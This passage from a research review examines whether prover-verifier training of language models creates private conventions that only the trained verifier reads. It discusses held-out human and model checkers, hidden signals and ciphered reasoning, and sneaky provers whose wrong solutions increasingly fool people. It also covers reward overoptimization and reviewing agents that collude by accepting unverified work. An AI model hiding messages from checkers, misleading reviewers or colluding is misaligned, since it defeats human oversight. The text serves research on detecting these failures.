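The sneaky role can supply enough wrong solutions, but if all the correct ones come from the helpful role, a verifier will score well just by recognising the role. A better test also compares correct and wrong solutions from the same role. This is possible because the helpful prover makes some mistakes and the sneaky prover sometimes gets the right answer by accident.

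Verifiers trained on comparisons give scores with no natural cut-off between accepting and rejecting. Researchers can choose a cut-off for each checker using a separate set of solutions, or they can report the ROC AUC for correct against wrong solutions, which needs no cut-off.

### From a new seed to a person

Held-out checkers differ in how similar they are to the verifier that trained the prover. The usual order, from most to least similar, is as follows.

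| Held-out checker | What changes | What it may still share with the trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Order of training examples and a few initial weights | Pretrained weights, training data, size |
| New data | Solutions used to train it as a verifier | Pretrained weights, size |
| New size | Capacity and pretrained weights | Developer's pretraining data and methods |
| New family | Developer, pretraining and often architecture | Public text used by most developers |
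| Person | Almost everything | Conventions of written mathematics |

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) uses a similar scale for games. It distinguishes self-play, cross-play with agents trained independently by the same method, and cross-play with agents trained by another method.

Testing with a near checker is an easy way to find bad provers. Hu and colleagues argue that agents that fail with partners trained by the same method from other seeds are unlikely to succeed with partners trained differently, let alone with people. Success with a near checker is much weaker evidence than failure, because agents' scores in Hanabi dropped when their partners were people instead of agents from other seeds.

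The steps differ in size, and some may hardly matter. Wolski and colleagues tested other-play agents in Yokai, a cooperative game that can replace Hanabi as a test. They varied details of the training code such as the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and the number of layers. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so for this one method in this one game, changing the code was no harder a test than changing the seed. A new seed is probably an even weaker test for verifiers that share pretrained weights.

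There is more reason to expect a difference between model families. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, outsiders based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden information than those based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them decode, although stricter safeguards in the newer model could also explain the result.

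Researchers can also measure how similar a checker is to the prover instead of judging by the models' names. Lu and colleagues converted each model's solutions into vectors and calculated how similar two models' vectors were on the same problems. They found that verifiers are more lenient towards solvers like themselves, even across model families. A checker whose own solutions resemble the prover's is therefore a weak choice, whoever developed it.

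Human checkers differ most from the verifiers used in training and are usually the ones who matter, but their results are harder to interpret. A person may fail to check a solution correctly because the prover uses a private shorthand, because there isn't enough time, or because the person doesn't know enough mathematics. Giving the same people reference solutions under the same time limit helps to separate these causes.

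### Checkers that learn before they judge

A checker that trains on the prover's labelled solutions before the test can learn the prover's code. It might need only a few dozen examples to learn the "1150 G3 H75" shorthand for the paint problem. A high score would then show that the code is easy to learn, but not that a checker without that training could read it. Li and Bowling measured this ease of learning with new listeners in their signalling game.

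Most small models need some training before they can judge solutions. That training should use reference solutions or solutions from another run. It is doubtful whether a new verifier trained on stored solutions from the same run counts as held-out. Although it was not trained on the final prover's solutions, its training data reflects the habits of earlier provers that started from the same weights.

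Testing the same checker before and after it learns from the prover gives more information than either test alone. If the checker scores 0.60 at first and 0.90 after 50 solutions, the prover probably uses a private convention that is easy to teach. If it starts at 0.90, there was little to learn. If it stays at 0.60, the solutions may be unreadable or the checker may be too weak, and the checker's score on reference solutions helps to distinguish these cases. Putting a few solved examples in a language model's prompt also counts as learning.

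A model can work out a code while it reads. The longer Anwar and colleagues made outsiders think before answering in the coin task, the more often the outsiders worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant, and the smaller the gap became. A test should therefore fix how long each checker may think. If the checker stands in for a person with 45 seconds, unlimited thinking would make the solutions appear more readable than they would be to that person.

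### What held-out checkers miss

Verifiers that share training data may share a flaw. If two verifiers accept the same wrong solutions, their scores may be similar, but testing them against known answers will reveal the problem because both will have low balanced accuracy. A shared reliance on a superficial cue is harder to find. If both verifiers rely on an ending that restates the question, both will score similarly well on a prover whose correct solutions end that way.

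Anwar and colleagues give an example of a signal that outsiders can use as well as insiders. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, in a dataset where nationality determined the decision. The model without this training predicted the decision from the summaries as well as the trained model did, with about 88% accuracy. Their measure correctly shows no private code. But high accuracy and the lack of a gap between the models don't show whether a reader judged the application or only the summary's tone.

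A held-out checker also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Suppose researchers train 20 equally good provers and keep the one that scores best with a held-out checker. If the true balanced accuracy is 0.80 for all of them and the measurements have a standard error of 0.02, the winner will score about 0.84 on average by luck alone. Real differences between provers worsen the problem, because selection then favours whatever is easy for that particular checker to judge. The checker's judgements influence the choice of prover even though they never enter the prover's reward. Researchers can use one group of checkers during development and keep another unused until the end. They also need new problems, and Moya and colleagues used separate prompts to follow training and to report final results.

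A readable solution can also contain a signal that affects the trained verifier but not held-out checkers. The paint solution, for example, might set out every step clearly and also include a phrase that raises the trained verifier's score. A held-out checker would still judge the solution correctly from the steps. The excess gap reveals the phrase only if the phrase makes the trained verifier more accurate. If the verifier would have reached the same verdict from the steps alone, the phrase raises its score without changing its accuracy.

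Signals of this kind may be easier to develop than a full private notation. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that language models learn to hide a given message in innocent-looking text more easily than they learn to reason inside such text. Those models were trained to hide information, so the result does not show how often a prover would start doing so unprompted.

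### Rewording the solution

Rewording can reveal a second signal because it separates a solution's content from its presentation. Another model rewrites each solution, keeping the steps, numbers and answer but changing the words, sentence structure and layout. The trained verifier and the held-out checker score both versions. If the trained verifier's scores change much more than the held-out checker's, it was probably responding to the wording. The reference solutions need to be reworded and scored in the same way, because unfamiliar wording alone may lower a verifier's scores.

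If the scores don't change after rewriting, there may have been no hidden signal, or the signal may have survived. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) points out that the rewriting model must be too weak to read the hidden information and carry it over. A model from the prover's own family may therefore be a poor choice.

Stronger rewriting removes more signals from a text but can damage its content. Anwar and colleagues compared a light and a heavy method on text with signals they had planted. The light method left most of the signals at least partly readable, while the heavy method removed more but sometimes rounded figures, dropped details or added claims. One altered number can make a correct mathematical solution wrong, so someone has to check the reworded solutions against the originals before comparing scores.

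Rewording also can't remove a signal in a solution's content. If a prover includes an optional check of its arithmetic only in solutions meant to be accepted, a faithful rewrite will keep that check.

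## What tests with unseen checkers have found

Researchers have seldom tested provers with checkers that took no part in the training. In the most important test, Kirchner and colleagues used human checkers to find out whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for a person to check.

### People with 45 seconds per solution

They asked 75 contractors to judge solutions to grade-school problems from the test set. Some solutions came from the starting model, prompted with worked examples. Others came from a prover trained only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and the rest came from the helpful prover at the end of each round of the main run. For each problem and prover, the researchers took at most one correct and one wrong solution. They left out problems whose 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, which were about a third of the problems in each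 round.

Kirchner and colleagues assigned the solutions to contractors at random, giving everyone a balance of correct and wrong solutions from each prover. Contractors had 45 seconds for each solution, could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and had to guess if time ran out. To limit learning and fatigue, nobody worked for more than four hours or learned whether their judgements were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

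In the sample task, a pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad each weigh 50 pounds. A yellow snake weighs 10 pounds more than the frog, and a red bird 20 pounds less. The task is to find the total weight of a 20-pound container with one of each animal inside. The solution correctly gives 260 pounds, but it claims that the pink frog "is a green toad". The researchers instructed contractors to overlook language problems and judge whether the whole solution was mathematically valid, but seem to have scored these judgements against the final answer alone. If so, a contractor who rejected a solution with muddled working but the right answer would have been marked wrong.

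Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the prover trained only for correct answers, especially on problems that this prover often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions. Kirchner and colleagues published the accuracies as charts. The scale for human accuracy in their main chart runs from 0.65 to 0.85, so the provers it compares differ by at most 20 percentage points. If people misjudged 15% of the starting model's solutions, doubling their errors would lower their accuracy from 85% to 70%.

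Contractors checking the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the starting model's. The early rounds had apparently made them less legible, and the later rounds reversed that. The final prover was also much better at mathematics than the starting model. According to OpenAI, it achieved half the improvement that came from training only for correct answers.

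### Did the prover and verifier share a private convention?

The contractors were held-out checkers in the strict sense, and they improved over the rounds. They should have become slower and less accurate if each round had pushed the prover further into a shorthand that only its verifier understood. They could not have done well just by recognising the sneaky prover's style, because all the solutions, correct and wrong, came from the helpful role. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can go through several rounds of prover-verifier training without its solutions becoming understandable only to its verifier.

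People could still have ignored an extra signal that raised only the verifier's score. The excess gap might reveal such a signal, but Kirchner and colleagues did not report the figures needed to calculate it.

The prover trained only for correct answers is a useful baseline for legibility but not for private conventions. It never trained with a verifier, so its unintelligible solutions can't be a code shared with one. Because every run with a verifier reset it, the study can't show whether the resets, the sneaky role or something else kept the solutions readable.

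Length of training is another possible explanation. The prover trained only for correct answers ran continuously for 3,000 or 7,000 steps, while the helpful prover was reset to its starting weights at the beginning of every round. Both started from the same weights and had the same small penalty for moving away from them, so a readable starting point was not enough to keep solutions readable. But Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

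The result also comes from a single dataset of easy problems whose solutions follow a fairly standard pattern. Private notation would save little in a solution that is three or four lines of arithmetic. The starting models had extra training on human-written mathematics, including some of this dataset's training problems, and the researchers reported no human judgements for the run without that extra training. Harder mathematics would be a more demanding test, because its standard notation is long and a private abbreviation would save more.

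### Wrong solutions that fool people too

Kirchner and colleagues had earlier run a pilot study with ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution. The pilot included sneaky solutions, as well as solutions from training with a verifier as large as the prover and from the iterative goodharting variant, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score.

Contractors judged a fairly high share of sneaky solutions correctly, but this share fell over the rounds. With the goodharting variant, their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds.

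The contractors in the pilot saw all the solutions from one round before the next, and the work took a month. The researchers admit that any trend over the rounds could therefore reflect practice or fatigue. Practice should have made people better at spotting errors, so it is unlikely to explain the decline on sneaky solutions, but fatigue could. In the goodharting variant, either effect could have hidden a real change.

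Still, the sneaky solutions suggest that the decline was at least partly real. OpenAI published two for the problem about Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father, where the right answer is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A reader can find that error by checking the arithmetic. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the problem to find the error.

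Kirchner and colleagues also used GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating within each solution stayed very low. Later solutions were therefore mostly sound, but GPT-4 could still detect the flawed part. GPT-4 was a held-out checker here, although the models in training also came from the GPT-4 family.

The pilot's findings on sneaky solutions concern errors that the prover exploits. A wrong solution that convinces the verifier through a private signal should not become more convincing to people, so if the decline in people's accuracy was real, the verifier and the contractors were missing some of the same mistakes. That would support using a small model as a stand-in for a human reader, but it would also mean that a sneaky prover trained against the model learns to mislead people.

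### Gold reward models as outside judges

Researchers were scoring trained models with judges outside their reward before prover-verifier training of language models began. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made this a standard experiment. In its design, a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters, and a policy trains against a smaller proxy that learned from the gold model's labels. Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues later used the same design.

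The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, even while the proxy's score continued to rise. With larger proxies, the policy reached a higher gold score before the decline.

A gold model is only partly a held-out checker. The proxy learns any bias in the gold model's labels, and comparing their scores can't reveal an error they share. In the original design, the proxy also stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the proxy and policy could not adapt to each other and develop a private convention.

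A judge from another model family would be more independent. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used such judges, but mostly for other purposes. Rentschler and Roberts included them in the reward, so the judges were part of training. Lu and colleagues used them to select finished solutions from models that had not trained against a verifier. No published study appears to have trained a prover against one verifier and then tested it on verifiers from families not used in training.

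### One model reads another's reasoning

There is better evidence on whether models from different developers can use one another's ordinary reasoning. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, had one model answer a problem using another model's reasoning in place of its own. A separate model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, so that the answering model couldn't copy it.

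One of their two tests used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. The table shows how often each reader gave exactly the right answer. The bold entries on the diagonal are for models that used their own reasoning.

| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B reads | OpenThinker 7B reads | GPT-OSS 20B reads | QwQ 32B reads | DAPO 32B reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
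| None | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron | **0.14** | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OpenThinker | 0.21 | **0.24** | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.26 | 0.44 | **0.43** | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| QwQ | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | **0.38** | 0.37 |
| DAPO | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | **0.41** |

This is almost a cross-play table. The models did no better with their own reasoning (the diagonal, which averages 0.32) than with another model's (the other 20 combinations, which average 0.33). Which model wrote the reasoning mattered much more than whether the same model read it. Reasoning from the three larger models led to average accuracies of 0.37 to 0.39, compared with 0.23 and 0.24 for the two smaller ones.

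Four of the five models are built on Qwen models, and the fifth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Reasoning from GPT-OSS raised the average accuracy of the other four from 0.26 with no reasoning to 0.39, while their own reasoning raised it only to 0.29. The reasoning was therefore useful to models from another family, at least in the direction from GPT-OSS to the Qwen-based models.

The result was worse in the other direction. GPT-OSS answered 45% of the problems correctly with no reasoning, but only 24% with Nemotron's reasoning and 26% with OpenThinker's. With reasoning from the two larger Qwen-based models it scored 39%, a drop of six problems out of 100, which could be chance. GPT-OSS evidently understood the smaller models' reasoning well enough to follow it to wrong answers, but a good verifier would have rejected it. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can follow written steps, while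 prover-verifier training needs readers that can also check them.

Pal and colleagues also measured consistency, which is how often two models give the same answer after reading the same reasoning. On the medical problems, shared reasoning raised consistency from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%, though some of this agreement was on wrong answers. In their other test, models had to infer an instruction from five pairs of inputs and outputs, and consistency rose from 54% to 62%. This test is less informative about accuracy, because the score was based on similarity of wording and hardly varied between conditions.

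Their best results for consistency came from reasoning that several models wrote together. At each step, two generators each proposed three continuations of up to 15 tokens, and a third model added the one that was least surprising under its own predictions. This tailors the reasoning to the third model only mildly, because that model chose among ordinary continuations and the generators were never trained to produce ones it would choose. When QwQ and DAPO wrote and GPT-OSS chose, the five readers' average accuracy was 0.40, about the same as the 0.39 with GPT-OSS's reasoning alone.

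None of these models had trained with one of the others as a verifier, so the table can't show whether training a pair together creates private conventions. Researchers could compare the same models after prover-verifier training with this baseline. A large gap between the diagonal and the other combinations after that training would be hard to attribute to earlier differences between model families.

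### Does training for correct answers make reasoning harder to follow?

Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the medical problems, rewarding correct answers and using no verifier model. They gave the models' reasoning from before and after training to the same five readers.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
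| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, before | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, after | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

This appears to contradict the loss of legibility that Kirchner and colleagues found when they trained only for correct answers. The Llama model's reasoning became much more useful to other models, which were almost as accurate after reading it as the Llama model itself. The DeepSeek model's reasoning led other models to agree more often but not to be right more often.

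The two results are compatible because the studies gave their readers different tasks. A language model has no 45-second limit, so it can work through long, repetitive reasoning that a person wouldn't have time to finish. It also scores well here if it reaches the right answer, even if it couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. In addition, both trained models started out very weak at the task, so their working may have become clearer or more complete as they learned to do the calculations. The provers whose solutions became unintelligible were much stronger on much easier problems.

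Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer-science and healthcare researchers to rate four kinds of reasoning on ten medical problems, with each participant seeing five examples. The participants rated GPT-OSS's reasoning significantly less clear than DAPO's (p < 0.0001), even though the two were about equally useful to other models. Consistency among models predicted the ratings better than accuracy did, but a comparison of only four kinds of reasoning is weak evidence for a general rule.

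The participants rated how clear the reasoning seemed and how confident they were that they understood it. They did not have to judge whether it was correct, because many lacked the medical knowledge. They could therefore have given high ratings to reasoning that reads smoothly but is wrong. Even so, the difference between GPT-OSS and DAPO is a reason not to rely on model readers alone to decide whether people can follow a solution.

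### Agents that approve each other's work

Another recent cross-play test involves agents that review each other. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to stop approving work without the required evidence, then paired it with an untrained partner. They used a game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026).

Two agents play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, both complete a task, such as analysing some code, exchange messages and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving its partner's complete work log, but the log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and the messages in one episode can carry only about 1,000. An agent that follows this rule must therefore always reject. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept.

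After each episode, an agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether its partner's work was actually correct. The untrained model gets 87% of its tasks right, so accepting blindly earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. Agents start by following the rule, learn from the feedback that rejecting is usually scored as wrong, and then find reasons to accept, without trying to deceive anyone.

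During training, Luo and colleagues left this feedback in place but based the reward on the evidence. An agent that had received the whole log earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that had not received it earned 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting. They trained Qwen3.6-27B this way on 192 games of six episodes each.

In self-play, two trained agents colluded in 1.0% of episodes, compared with 65.0% for two untrained agents. The trained agents might have been honest only because neither invited the other to cheat, so the researchers paired a trained agent with an untrained one on ten new sequences of tasks. Both agents accepted collusion in 8.5% of those episodes.

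Collusion needs two agents, so either one can prevent it by refusing. The reviewer's own verdicts are a better measure of whether its behaviour depends on its partner.

| Reviewer | Partner | Verdicts that accept without the full log |
|---|---|---:|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

The trained reviewer accepted only slightly more often with an untrained partner than with a trained one, and the untrained reviewer hardly changed when its partner was trained. The improvement therefore came from the trained agent itself, not from an understanding between two trained agents. It also held when the rule was reworded. In six-episode games with the new wording, trained pairs never colluded, while untrained pairs colluded in 51.7% of episodes.

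The result is encouraging for training reviewers, but it provides little evidence about legibility. A reviewer could follow the rule without understanding a solution, because a simple text comparison could determine whether the log had arrived. An outsider could also easily see the collusion in the messages and verdicts, unlike a private code. The test gave a trained reviewer a new partner, which is closer to Anil and colleagues' attacks on a frozen verifier than to giving a prover's solutions to a new reader. The new partner was also similar to the old one, since it was the same Qwen model without the additional training.

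Luo and colleagues cite Cahyono's *Sticky collusion* (2026) as finding that agents that had learned to collude kept accepting unverified work after researchers replaced their partner and removed the incentive. Those agents had learned the habit from experience with a partner, whereas a prover's habits are stored in its weights. If the same holds for provers despite this difference, that is a further reason to reset both models and not only the verifier.
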